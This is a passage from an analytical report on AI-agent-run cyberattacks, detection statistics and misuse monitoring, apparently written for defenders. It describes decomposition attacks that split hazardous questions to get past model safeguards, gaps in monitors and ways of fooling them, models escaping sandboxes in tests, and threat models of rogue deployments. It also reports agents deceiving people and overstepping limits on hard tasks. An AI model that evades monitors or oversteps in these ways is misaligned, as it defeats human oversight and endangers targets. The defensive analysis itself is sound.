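According to Faisal, the agent that attacked Perplexity created disposable accounts and explored the company's systems at a low rate between October 24 and 28. On November 2 it sent about 48,000 requests in 13 minutes, an average of 62 a second. Two more bursts of about 15 minutes followed the next day. The probing had stopped by November 8.

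Perplexity's monitoring flagged the surge on November 2. Neither Faisal nor Markovic mentions an alarm during the quiet days in October, so the agent may have gone unnoticed until it sped up. The agent used more than 40 email accounts and about 290 intermediary addresses to avoid being blocked. These made its requests appear to come from many visitors, but did not spread them out over time.

GTG-1002's campaign was intense too, but Anthropic measured its rate of several requests a second as the model's provider, and the group was attacking many organizations in parallel. Three requests a second across 30 targets would be only one every ten seconds at each. Anthropic says the sustained nature of the attack eventually triggered detection, and it doesn't report that any victim had raised the alarm. An AI-run campaign may therefore be obvious to the company supplying the model, a watcher that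 human hackers don't have, but fairly inconspicuous to its victims.

The attackers who used exploit_agent seem to have chosen to accept its noise. Google's investigators concluded that tools of this kind sacrifice stealth for speed. Speed matters in an attack based on a security update, because fewer sites remain vulnerable as more of them install the update. But rushed attacks don't always work. After an update fixed two flaws in PHP, a programming language used by many websites, hundreds of supposed attacks on those flaws appeared within days, and most didn't work.

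Other reports from 2026 describe similar haste. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) reports on a criminal who used a team of agents. Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) warns of "machine-speed intrusions" by attackers using ARTEX, another agent framework built for security testing. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes criminals who went from one stolen token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Another criminal attacked roughly 30 AI companies in about four days, repeating one method with small changes.

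In *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, Unit 42, the research team of the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, reports that agents in several campaigns used standard tools and left distinct operational traces (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026). This is better evidence that investigators can recognize agents than that agents are always easy to detect, because a distinct trace can still be hard to notice.

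These attackers used standard tools, which suggests that they weren't relying on rare technical skill. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion from 832 accounts it banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. In its analysis, orchestration, meaning how well users organize agents into a working system, now separates high-risk users from low-risk ones. Good orchestration can let agents keep memory and resume work, but it can also let users attack more targets at once.

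Many of the attackers also had reasons to hurry. Stolen credentials stop working when their owner notices, and extortion pays only once the victim knows about it. Human criminals already tried to work fast before agents arrived. The haste in these cases may therefore reflect the operators' goals more than the agents' limits. Spies benefit more from patience, so espionage campaigns are a better place to look for it.

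### Signs of patience

The best evidence of patience comes from GTG-20006, a Russian espionage operation described in Anthropic's 2026 report. Anthropic's attribution is consistent with public reports linking the group to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for the spies behind the SolarWinds campaign. The group targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Its agents checked whether security products could detect its malware, and kept changing and rebuilding it until none did.

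The agents could fail a hundred times without alerting a victim because much of the trial and error took place before the malware was used. In the simple model of retries, those failures have a close to zero chance of being detected, and the victim sees only the version that works. Counting only the attempts that reach a victim would therefore make the attacker look patient and highly skilled, when much of the work was rapid repetition.

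GTG-20006 also ran scheduled jobs that renewed stolen access tokens and copied files from victims' cloud storage with no human involvement. Renewing a token only maintains access, but returning for new files is the sort of slow collection that APT1's staff used to do by hand. People still made the individual targeting decisions, and Anthropic doesn't say how long the jobs copied any one victim's files.

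Some of the work in a second operation, GTG-10007, continued while the people running it were away. Anthropic traced it to Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates. They saved target lists, stolen passwords and standing instructions so that each session could continue from the last. One of their workflows searched network equipment for flaws and found more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month.

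However, this operation is much better evidence of persistent research than of persistent intrusion. In the unattended work, thirteen agents downloaded material from websites on a schedule, including publicly accessible US military and government pages. The unattended search for flaws used copies of the products in the operators' own lab. In their manual break-ins, the operators concentrated on victims in China.

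Anthropic says the most autonomous operations in its report ran "for hours or days at a time". Even the two-week attacks of autumn 2026 were far shorter than the average BRICKSTORM intrusion.

### Have quiet campaigns escaped notice?

A campaign built to stay hidden for a year would probably not be public yet, because agents have done most of the work in known attacks only since about September 2025. If quiet AI-run campaigns began at a steady rate from the middle of that month and each stayed hidden for 393 days, the BRICKSTORM average, defenders would have discovered only 12% of them by early December 2026. The share would be 73% if each stayed hidden for 122 days, the median for espionage cases in 2025.

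So this reply works well for exceptionally stealthy campaigns but less well for ordinary espionage. It is stronger if such campaigns have grown more common, because more of them would be recent. Even after a campaign is discovered, investigators have to recognize that an agent did the work, and someone has to publish the case.

Investigators found some of the known attacks without relying on a victim to notice a flood of requests. Malbear Labs came across the telecom attack in a routine search for files exposed online, and Anthropic caught GTG-1002 through its use of Claude. If patient campaigns were common, searches like these should have turned up a few, which counts against the idea that many have gone unnoticed. But a search for exposed files may miss patient attackers, since someone who leaves an agent's transcripts in an open directory is probably not the sort of attacker who would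 stay hidden for a year.

Some activity may be going unreported. Censys, which scans the internet, found far more activity involving ARTEX than the reported campaigns account for, according to a November headline in Infosecurity Magazine. Some of it could be legitimate security testing, which is the purpose of frameworks like ARTEX. The *2026 H1 APT Report* (2026) from TrendAI, which sells security products, describes state-aligned groups using AI in more stages of their attacks while hiding their infrastructure inside trusted services. These groups are the most likely to want a patient agent, but using AI to write malware doesn't necessarily mean letting an agent run the campaign.

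Better evidence would come from the attackers' side, where logs can reveal an attack that no victim noticed. *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026) analyzes logs of prompts that Talos, Cisco's security research arm, collected from attackers' own machines. Logs showing an agent returning to one target every few weeks, with notes from its earlier visits, would be strong evidence of patience. So would traces of an agent in the records of a long intrusion that investigators had attributed to people.

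AI companies could also help settle the question with records they already hold. Anthropic could publish how long each of the 832 banned accounts had pursued the same target and how far apart its sessions were. If nearly all the accounts attacked in bursts, that would be decent evidence that attackers rarely use commercial models patiently. It would be much weaker evidence about attackers who run open-weight models on their own machines, where no provider can see the requests.

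## How can slow, faint activity be detected?

Perplexity's monitoring flagged a sudden surge of requests, but detecting an attacker who sends eight an hour requires a different kind of alarm. Security professionals call an attack "low and slow" when the attacker spreads the activity so thinly over time that no single event looks suspicious.

Many alarms judge one event at a time or count events over a few minutes. Suppose a company's staff mistype their passwords about 100 times a day in total, and an alarm goes off when one account has 20 failed logins in ten minutes. The alarm will catch a crude password-guessing program, but not someone who adds ten failed logins a day across the whole company, because it doesn't add up failures across accounts or days. In the simple model of retries, this defender's detection chance is zero, and an attacker who keeps going always finishes eventually.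 Setting the alarm at three failed logins might help a little, but it would also go off whenever someone forgot a password.

A defender can do better by carrying evidence over from one day to the next.

### Adding up small deviations

The cumulative sum test, which the British statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, keeps a running total of how far each day's count exceeds the normal level:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − k)

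Here x_t is how far the count on day t lies above its average, measured in standard deviations (roughly the usual size of the day-to-day variation). Subtracting the allowance k every day stops ordinary fluctuations from building up, and the total, S_t, never falls below zero. The alarm goes off when S_t rises above a threshold, h.

Say the company's 100 daily failed logins have a standard deviation of 10, and the defender sets k to 0.5 and h to 5. An attacker then starts adding about ten failed logins a day. The first eight days might look like this:

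| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed logins | 112 | 104 | 118 | 109 | 115 | 97 | 121 | 116 |
| Running total | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 4.1 | 5.2 |

The alarm goes off on day 8. A common alternative, the three-sigma rule, raises an alarm only when a single day's count is more than three standard deviations above average. Here that means above 130, and the counts on all eight days are well below that.

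The next table gives the average number of days before each test raises an alarm, assuming that daily counts follow a bell curve, that one day's count doesn't affect the next, and that both tests detect only increases.

| Rise in the daily level, in standard deviations | Three-sigma rule | Cumulative sum (k = 0.5, h = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None (a false alarm) | 741 | 931 |
| 0.1 | 536 | about 410 |
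| 0.25 | 336 | about 140 |
| 0.5 | 161 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

In a worked example from JMP, which makes statistical software, a chart takes 10.4 observations on average to detect a shift and goes 465 between false alarms. A chart that detected only rises would go 931 between false alarms, but JMP's also detects falls, which doubles the number of false alarms.

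The cumulative sum detects a rise of one standard deviation about four times as fast as the three-sigma rule, with slightly fewer false alarms, though it is a little slower to catch a sudden large jump. Its advantage shrinks for very faint signals, to a factor of 2.4 for a rise of a quarter of a standard deviation and 1.3 for a tenth. For a rise of a tenth, alarms come only about twice as often as they would with no attacker, so a single alarm is weak evidence of an attack.

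Part of that loss comes from the settings, since the test works best when k is about half the rise the defender hopes to catch. With k at 0.125 and h at about 12.9, false alarms are just as rare, and the test detects a rise of a quarter of a standard deviation in about 80 days instead of 140. But it then takes 15 days instead of 10 to detect a rise of one standard deviation, so a defender might run both versions side by side.

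An attacker gets more tries before the alarm by slowing down. At ten failed logins a day, it gets about 100. At 2.5 a day, against the test tuned for faint signals, it gets about 200, but takes eight times as long to make them.

The choice of test can determine whether an attack succeeds. An attacker with a 10% chance of success per try would fail about 270 times during the 30-step attack described earlier, which would take 27 days at ten failures a day. The three-sigma rule would miss the whole attack 54% of the time, while the cumulative sum would usually raise an alarm within two weeks.

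These are averages, and individual waits vary a lot. In a simulation by SigmaXL, another maker of statistical software, half the runs with no real change raised a false alarm within 255 observations. Both tests would also raise more false alarms on real logs than the table shows, because real logs don't follow a bell curve neatly. Failed logins jump on Monday mornings, and a single phone with an old saved password can produce hundreds of failures in a day.

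### Linking events instead of counting them

Counting events helps only if the defender knows which events to count. An intruder with a working password may cause no failed logins and may do each suspicious thing only once.

Provenance-based detection connects events by using a computer's logs to build a provenance graph, a record of which process (a running program) read or wrote which file, started which other process, or contacted which network address. For example, an email attachment might start a program that saves a small file. Five weeks later, another program opens that file, reads a list of passwords and contacts an unfamiliar address. An alarm that judged these events separately might ignore all of them, but the graph links the attachment to the address through the saved file, despite the five-week gap.

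HOLMES, a well-known system from 2019, looks for such chains using rules written by experts. According to *APT-MCL* (2026), its key component maps raw log entries to suspicious behaviors, using sources such as MITRE's catalogue of attackers' methods. HOLMES then connects related behaviors into the stages of an attack, so five weak signs in one chain count for more than the same five signs on unrelated machines. Such rules can be accurate, and an analyst can see why an alarm went off, but experts have to keep rewriting them as attackers change their methods.

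UNICORN, published a year later, learns what normal activity looks like instead. It repeatedly condenses the growing graph into a compact summary, so it can follow a machine for a long time without storing every event. It flags the machine when the summaries stop changing in the usual way. This can reveal an attack nobody has seen before, but it can also raise a false alarm when, for example, an accountant installs new software.

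More recent systems mostly use graph neural networks, which learn patterns from the connections in a graph. *Cutting the Fuse* (2025) says that these systems detect attacks well, but that false alarms and alerts nobody can act on remain critical bottlenecks. *How Far Should We Need to Go* (2026) tested five leading provenance systems in industrial settings and found that they performed poorly against real attacks. When normal activity changed frequently, three of the five had false-positive rates above 23% even without an attack.

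Detectors that do well in research papers can fail in a company, partly because of the data they were tested on. Much of the research relies on public recordings of staged attacks, especially from a program run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. A typical exercise lasted about two weeks, so a perfect score on that data doesn't show that a detector can connect a break-in with a theft ten months later.

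How good a detector looks also depends on the measure used. Suppose a graph contains a million items, 50 of which belong to an attack, and a detector flags 10,000 items, including all 50. It has found the whole attack and classified 99% of the items correctly, but only one in 200 flagged items belongs to the attack, and an analyst would have to pick those out. Such problems worry researchers enough that two 2026 papers, *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* and *Where the Numbers Come From*, are devoted to how this field evaluates its systems.

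Long campaigns are also harder to trace because the longer a program runs, the more harmless events the graph connects to malicious ones. A browser that stays open for weeks may read 10,000 files and write 1,000. The logs usually don't show which of the files it read affected which of those it wrote, so the graph has to allow for ten million possible links.

### Regular call-backs and decoys

Malicious programs inside a network often contact their operators at regular intervals to get instructions. The messages may be tiny, but their timing can reveal them. Suppose a laptop contacts the same outside address 24 times a day. If a person causes those contacts, they will bunch together during working hours, with long gaps at night, whereas a timer will space them about an hour apart. A defender can measure how much the gaps vary. Contacts at random times that average one an hour have gaps with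 a standard deviation of about an hour, while a timer's gaps might vary by a couple of minutes.

Plenty of harmless software also works on a timer, including email programs and update checkers. Counting how many of the company's machines contact the address helps distinguish it from suspicious activity. If 4,000 laptops contact the address every hour, it probably belongs to a software supplier, but if only one does, it is worth investigating. This method still needs enough call-backs to show a pattern. A program that calls once a week leaves four or five records in a month, so a defender would need many months of logs.

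Decoy credentials work no matter how slowly the attacker moves. A decoy is a password or access key that looks real but that nobody has a legitimate reason to use. A single attempt to use it justifies an alarm, so the defender doesn't need a baseline of normal activity or have to combine weak signals over time.

Persistence makes decoys more effective. If 2% of the credentials in a network are decoys and an intruder tries credentials at random, it has a 64% chance of using at least one decoy in 50 tries and an 87% chance in 100. Decoys therefore work best against an agent that keeps testing everything it finds, and much less well against one that already has all the access it needs and never looks for more.

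A decoy key in the public dataset where an agent found working Hugging Face credentials might have given the company a day's warning in July. But strangers and automatic scanners also try keys they find in public, so that alarm would have been less informative than one from a decoy hidden inside Hugging Face's own network. Inside a network, most false alarms come from curious employees and the company's own security tests.

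### What limits these methods in practice

Intrusions are rare, so most alarms are false even with a very good test. A company that runs the cumulative sum separately on each of 10,000 accounts, with one false alarm per account every 931 days, gets about 75 false alarms a week. Raising h from 5 to 9.3 cuts that to about one a week, but detecting a rise of one standard deviation then takes 19 days instead of 10. The reduction seems worth the extra nine days. With the same reduction in false alarms, the three-sigma rule would take almost four years to detect that rise. Adding up evidence over time therefore helps a defender more when it has more accounts to watch.

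Every alert also takes an analyst's time. If a provenance system wrongly flagged 23% of 10,000 programs a day and each alert took ten minutes to check, the company would need about 48 analysts working eight-hour days. With a 1% false-positive rate, it would need about two. Even when responders investigate an alert, they may not stop the activity. OpenAI's responders traced the June 27 alert to a hacking test and let the test continue.

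Logs often don't last as long as the campaign. If a company deletes its logs after 90 days, investigators of an average BRICKSTORM intrusion, which lasts 393 days, would see only the last 23% of it. They could find out what the spies did recently but not how they got in, so they might not close off that route. A 2021 White House memorandum told US federal agencies to keep most kinds of log for 30 months, which would cover the average BRICKSTORM intrusion but not a five-year one like Volt Typhoon's longest. The cumulative sum works better than most methods when old logs are gone, because it summarizes past activity in a single number that takes almost no space to store. But investigators still need the original logs to find out who set off the alarm.

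Normal activity also changes over time. If the company in the login example grows by 1% a month, its daily failed logins will rise from 100 to 113 in a year, an increase of more than one standard deviation, with no attacker involved. Recalculating the average from the last 30 days would fix that, but an intruder's activity would then become part of the average within a month, which would defeat a test that needs 80 days to find a faint signal. If the defender sets the average even 2.5 logins too low, a false alarm comes about every 140 days instead of every 931. Comparing each account with similar accounts over the same period helps, because growth tends to affect them all while an intruder usually affects a few.

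### Harm spread over many conversations

AI companies face a similar problem with their users, because most safeguards check only one request or conversation at a time. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues give the example of people who applied for remote jobs under false identities and used language models at each stage of recruitment. A request for a cover letter or for help with an interview question looks harmless on its own, so a company can detect the fraud only by looking at the whole series of requests.

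To measure how much splitting up a request helps an attacker, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, wrote 50 hazardous biology questions that a weak model couldn't answer and that well-guarded models normally refused. Asked directly, GPT-5 gave the right answer 1.3% of the time. When the researchers divided each question into harmless-looking parts and combined the answers, the figure rose to 50.6%. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it rose from 3% to 46%. For o3-mini, an OpenAI model that seldom refused, it hardly changed (78% and 81%). Splitting a request therefore helps most against the models with the strictest safeguards. The real benefit to an attacker is smaller than the rise from 1.3% to 50.6%, because the questions were multiple choice and a fair number could be answered correctly by guessing.

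Brown and colleagues propose stateful defenses, which they call promising. These defenses record each user's requests and block the user once the combined evidence is strong enough. The method is similar to a cumulative sum, except that a model has to judge how suspicious each request is in light of the others.

A company can't block many honest customers, however, so *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) treats the share of attacks caught at a fixed false-positive rate as a key measure of a monitor. Suppose 1,000 of a company's ten million users are attackers, and its monitor catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 0.5% of everyone else. It flags 900 attackers and about 50,000 innocent people, so only one flagged user in 57 is an attacker. At that rate, a flag justifies investigating an account further but not closing it.

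Keeping more history may not be enough to detect slow, faint activity. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* describes an experiment in which an agent spread a hidden task over a series of proposed code changes. Monitors that were only given more of the history missed the task, and only a monitor that tracked how suspicion built up caught it. A long history contains a lot of innocent material, and a model that rereads it from scratch each time has to find the few relevant pieces again.

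*Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) describes a more selective system. When a request arrives, the system searches earlier conversations for requests that seem to serve the same goal, even if they are worded quite differently, and then judges the group together. The paper recommends this for deciding which cases to review, but not as a complete defense. It doesn't establish how common such attacks are, because that would require private logs that only AI companies hold.

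All these methods depend on knowing which requests belong together. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested ten monitoring policies that lacked reliable information about which requests were linked. Every policy either failed to stop attacks or blocked too many legitimate requests, with the limit set at 1% of legitimate requests for the same kinds of help that attackers wanted and 0.5% of unrelated ones. They also proved that a defense that works against a single attempt can fail against an attacker who keeps retrying, so persistence can help an attacker get past the monitor as well as the target's defenses. They suggest remedies including more reliable links between accounts and the people behind them, and making new identities costly.

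### What a longer memory costs in privacy

A monitor can only connect requests that the company still has. If someone makes one request a week for 20 weeks and the company deletes conversations after 30 days, the company never holds more than five of the requests at once. Keeping conversations for six months would let the monitor see all 20.

But the company would then hold six months of conversations from every user, nearly all of whom have done nothing wrong. People ask chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and debts. A break-in, a court order or a dishonest employee would expose more of this information, and honest users might stop asking legitimate questions. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* lists consent and control over who may search the records among the unsolved problems of its method.

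Instead of the full text, the company could keep a running suspicion score for each account. A score takes up almost no space and reveals far less than a transcript, but nobody can reinterpret it later. If the third request looked innocent in March and only makes sense beside the fifteenth in June, a score from March won't help. As a compromise, the company could delete most conversations quickly and keep those that touch on a short list of dangerous subjects, though that would still put many biology students and security professionals in the long-term records.

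OpenAI already uses AI agents and human reviewers to investigate after the fact, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. Investigating afterward lets them combine information from several accounts as they search for users involved in hacking or biological weapons, among other things. OpenAI also restricts some of its most capable cyber defense and biology tools to vetted users.

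Restricting the most dangerous abilities to vetted users seems better than retaining everyone's conversations for longer. Vetting provides the link between requests and people that Sun and colleagues found missing, and it does so only for users who want those abilities. However, a student or a small security firm may not pass the vetting. Neither approach affects attackers who run open-weight models on their own machines, so their activity has to be detected at the target.

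### Watching a company's own agents

A company that runs its own agents has fewer of these problems. It knows which actions belong to which run, can read the agents' reasoning, and doesn't have to weigh customers' privacy. It can also stop an agent at any moment.

OpenAI built a monitor for the long-running model it tested internally in 2026. The monitor reviews the whole run for signs that the agent is getting around a restriction. It can pause the run for the user to review, and the user can resume it if nothing is wrong. OpenAI tested this by recreating a small number of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behavior, and the company judged everything they missed to be of low severity. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because replaying known failures can't show how well a monitor would catch new ones. OpenAI's monitoring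 also did not yet cover research runs like those in the Hugging Face intrusion.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists the layers of the monitoring system the company had by October: activation probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal signals, then a reviewing model, an investigative agent, a stage of automated investigation, and finally people. Layers can greatly reduce the amount people have to check. If each of three automatic layers cleared 95% of the harmless events it received, a million events would leave 125 for people to check. But a real problem reaches a person only if every layer passes it on. If each of the three layers passed on 95% of the real problems it received, people would see about 86% of them.

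METR reported in October 2026 that outside testers had found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents.

Monitoring is now much wider. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, says OpenAI monitors all internal uses of its models that involve tools. During research, it trains its most capable models without live internet access and monitors everything they do. If one reaches the internet anyway, the system alerts security staff and pauses the work. A central system called Control Room can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. 日本時事新聞 explains that this works without each researcher's program needing its own off switch, and that the models' output also stops if Control Room fails.

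Most of the remaining delay comes after detection, as an incident on September 20 shows. A research agent used a configuration error to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person started investigating three minutes later, but the work continued for about another two and a half hours. At the average rate of the Hugging Face attack on its busiest day, agents would have taken about 800 actions in that time. A faster off switch can't help much while people are still deciding whether to use it, so the automatic pause may matter more than the 35 seconds.

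The misbehavior OpenAI had to detect was relatively easy to spot. A training run has no legitimate reason to connect to the internet, so a single connection justifies an alarm, as any access to a decoy would. Monitoring becomes harder once employees start using a model for their work, because the model then has legitimate access to the internet and to OpenAI's source code and internal messages, and a harmful series of actions could consist entirely of permitted steps. When monitoring this internal use, OpenAI pays particular attention to data leaving the company. It also reviews the resulting alerts before releasing a model to the public, which gives faint warning signs a few more weeks to accumulate.

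This monitoring takes a lot of compute. Constantin (2026) reported the overhead in August in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. Persistent agents could push it higher, because a monitor that rereads the whole run after every step has more to read each time. It would read about 500,000 steps in total for a run of 1,000 steps, and about 50 million for a run of 10,000. Checking only after every hundredth step would cut the total for the 1,000-step run to 5,500, but the agent could do a lot of damage between checks. A monitor that keeps a running summary reads each step only once, but it may miss a connection to an early step that the summary left out.

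## In which threat models does persistence matter more than skill?

Suppose an attack has one hard step, and an agent has a 1% chance of getting past it on each try. With 50 independent tries, it has a 39% chance of succeeding at least once. Doubling the number of tries raises that to 63%, and doubling the chance per try instead raises it to 64%. On a step like this, twice the persistence is worth almost as much as twice the skill, unless the situation favors one of them.

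Four questions help to decide whether something does:

- Can the attacker repeat attempts cheaply?
- Do failures go unnoticed?
- Is there a route that an agent of this skill could take?
- Does the opportunity stay open?

The table shows what happens to the example when the answer to one of them is no.

| Situation | 50 tries at 1% | Twice the tries | Twice the chance per try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes to all four | 39% | 63% | 64% |
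| Money or the opportunity runs out after 50 tries | 39% | 39% | 64% |
| The defender notices one failure in 20 and ends the campaign | 16% | 17% | 28% |
| Half of all targets have no route the agent could take | 20% | 32% | 32% or more |

The last figure is a minimum because a more skilled agent might also find routes in some of the other targets. Every "no" therefore means that skill matters more or that the two matter about equally. Where they matter about equally, persistence is the more immediate worry, because an attacker can double an agent's persistence today by paying for a longer run, while doubling its skill usually means waiting for a better model.

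Here is how five threats compare.

| Threat | Cheap retries? | Failures unnoticed? | Route within reach? | Stays open? | What raises the risk more | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, poorly mapped corporate network | Yes | Mostly | Usually | Yes | Persistence for getting in, skill for reaching one particular system | Fairly high for getting in |
| Closely watched AI data center | Partly | No | Rarely | Partly | Skill | Fairly high, if the watching works |
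| Open-source project where trust comes slowly | Only across many projects | Mostly | Yes | For years | Persistence until the agent has earned trust, then skill | Moderate |
| Misaligned agent inside its developer | Yes | Depends on monitoring | Yes, for a small start | Until someone shuts it down | Persistence for starting, skill for surviving | Moderate for starting, low for surviving |
| Biological project | No | Often | Rarely | Usually | Skill | Fairly high |

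### A large, poorly mapped corporate network

A company with 50,000 employees has more ways in than its security staff know about, and it keeps creating new ones. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) lists 44 ways to steal an AI developer's techniques, many of which would work against any large organization. Security experts rated several as feasible even for an amateur with a few days and $1,000, including using exposed passwords, exploiting badly configured systems and tricking employees. These methods work mainly because defenders make mistakes, so an attacker needs to find those mistakes more than it needs technical brilliance.

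Suppose five of the company's 50,000 accounts have leaked passwords that nobody has changed, and an agent can check 100 accounts a day without attracting attention. Its chance of finding at least one of the five is 41% within 50 days and 67% within 100. A more skilled agent might choose better accounts to check, but skill doesn't affect whether a leaked password works.

Skill matters more once the agent is inside a network. On AISI's simulated corporate network, doubling the budget increased completed steps by at most about 15%, while moving to a model two months newer increased them by over a third. The simulation probably understates the value of persistence, because an agent that gets stuck among 20 machines has fewer alternatives than one in a network of thousands. An intruder that will take any valuable data can go wherever the network is weakest, but even in a large network, one that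 needs a particular system may have to get past a step it lacks the skill to complete.

The experts' ratings agree with Rob Joyce's claim that persistence and focus will get an attacker into any large network. But neither is a measured success rate, and both come from people whose job is to make defenders take such attacks seriously.

### A closely watched AI data center

A model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, are often the most valuable thing in an AI developer's data center. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the research organization RAND listed 38 ways to steal them. It judged that eight of these were probably feasible for leading state groups but not for criminal gangs or anyone weaker. Retrying a method doesn't help an attacker that can't carry it out at all.

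Good monitoring makes retries risky for the attacker, even where they could help, because each failure is a chance to be detected. In the 30-step attack, a defender who notices one failure in five stops almost every mediocre attacker but few experts, because experts fail less often.

What an attacker wants may also lose its value during a long campaign. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023, the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, the field's methods would become eight times as efficient while a thief spent two years stealing a technique.

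This argument is weakest in assuming that the center is closely watched. METR found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring as recently as October. That month, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described using the company's strongest models, with a lot of computation, to attack its own containment. The models found ways out of hardened virtual machines (simulated computers meant to keep a program confined), new paths to the internet, and ways to communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated.

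OpenAI's agents could fail any number of times because the company had asked them to try. An outside attacker could get some of the same freedom by practicing on its own copy of the software, much as the Russian group GTG-20006 tested its malware before using it. So persistence could matter a great deal in preparing an attack, even if the attacker gets only one or two tries at the real target.

Techniques are also easier to steal than weights. The weights of a large model can take up terabytes, but someone can explain a technique in a short conversation or read it off a screen. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted worried most about such human channels. An employee who brushes off a curious stranger rarely reports it, so an agent could approach hundreds of employees without much risk. Persistence may therefore matter more for stealing techniques than for stealing weights.

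### An open-source project where trust comes slowly

In the XZ Utils case, the attackers spent 29 months on one volunteer's project and nearly succeeded. If they had stopped halfway, they would have left behind only useful code. Persisting for another 29 months would have gained them nothing, because an engineer had already found the backdoor, though better programming might have prevented that discovery.

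Persistence is therefore close to a requirement here until the maintainer hands over control, after which skill determines what happens. Today's agents can already write useful code, so they can probably do most of the early work. Retrying within a project is slow, since losing the maintainer's trust can waste two years. But an agent can work on many projects at once, and most volunteers who decide not to share control will never suspect an attack.

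This judgment depends heavily on one well-documented case and could quickly go out of date. If agents flood projects with decent contributions, maintainers may stop treating two years of useful work as a sign of good faith and start asking for proof of identity, which would make an agent's persistence much less useful.

### A misaligned agent inside its developer

A misaligned agent pursues aims that its developer doesn't want. Such an agent might start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (May 2026) distinguishes between starting a rogue deployment and sustaining one. METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to its *Progress Report March* (2026), METR concluded that agents at these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small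 rogue deployment, but that they couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down.

Persistence helps an agent most with getting started, because an agent inside the company already has computers to run on and some credentials, and a failed attempt has no consequences for it unless someone notices. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the work or appear to finish it. The longer an agent stays stuck on such a task, the more chances it has to do this, and OpenAI saw more misconduct from HPIM agents that were allowed more reasoning.

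How many of those chances go unnoticed depends on the monitoring. A METR researcher who spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a misaligned model disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had been reading the researcher's notes. The models METR studied had to write out their reasoning to do anything difficult, so a monitor could read their plans as well as watch their actions.

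Surviving a shutdown effort depends more on stealth than on persistence. If investigators have a 50% chance of finding a rogue deployment each day, it has less than a 1% chance of lasting a week, however determined the agents are. If better stealth halves the daily chance of being found, the chance of lasting a week rises to 13%. METR found agents significantly weaker at stealth, strategic judgment, and anticipating what an opponent will do.

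The agents' records can outlast the agents, as they did after the July intrusion. If investigators stop every process but leave the notes and keys in place, they may only interrupt the campaign.

There is much less evidence about whether rogue deployments can survive than about whether agents can start them. METR's conclusion applies to the models of early 2026, and METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. It also knew of no agent that had taken extreme action to gain long-term power outside an artificial scenario. The agents in the July intrusion were trying to pass a test, so what they did when OpenAI shut them out is a poor guide to how agents trying to survive would behave.

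### A biological project

An agent needs a person or automated equipment to run laboratory experiments, and thinking for longer doesn't make living things grow faster. If each trial takes three weeks, a project can run 17 in a year. If each trial has a 1% chance of success, the project has a 16% chance of succeeding within the year. Working for a second year or doubling the chance per trial would each raise that to 29%. But a second year costs another year's rent, wages and materials, while advice that doubles the chance may cost almost nothing.

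Failures in a private laboratory can go unnoticed for years, so the risk of detection does little to discourage retries, although suspicious purchases can expose a project. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent several years and a lot of money trying to make biological weapons in the early 1990s, but its attempts caused no known deaths. It had more success with nerve gas, which killed about 20 people. The cult's persistence helped only when it had a method within its ability.

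Some of the work happens on a computer, where retrying is easy, and an agent could search the literature or compare designs for months. It would still need real experiments to learn which ideas were right. Automated laboratories could make skill matter less by running many trials at once, though someone would have to pay for the materials. How much skill and persistence differ in importance is very uncertain, because outsiders mostly don't know the real success rates.

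### How existing frameworks count effort

RAND grades attackers by what it calls operational capacity (OC). The 2026 report by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprints the five levels unchanged.

| Level | People | Time | Budget, up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | $1,000 |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million |
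| OC4 | 100 with experience in various fields | A year | $10 million |
| OC5 | 1,000 with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion |

OC3 also includes insiders, who have fewer resources but better access. The higher levels have advantages in infrastructure and state support too.

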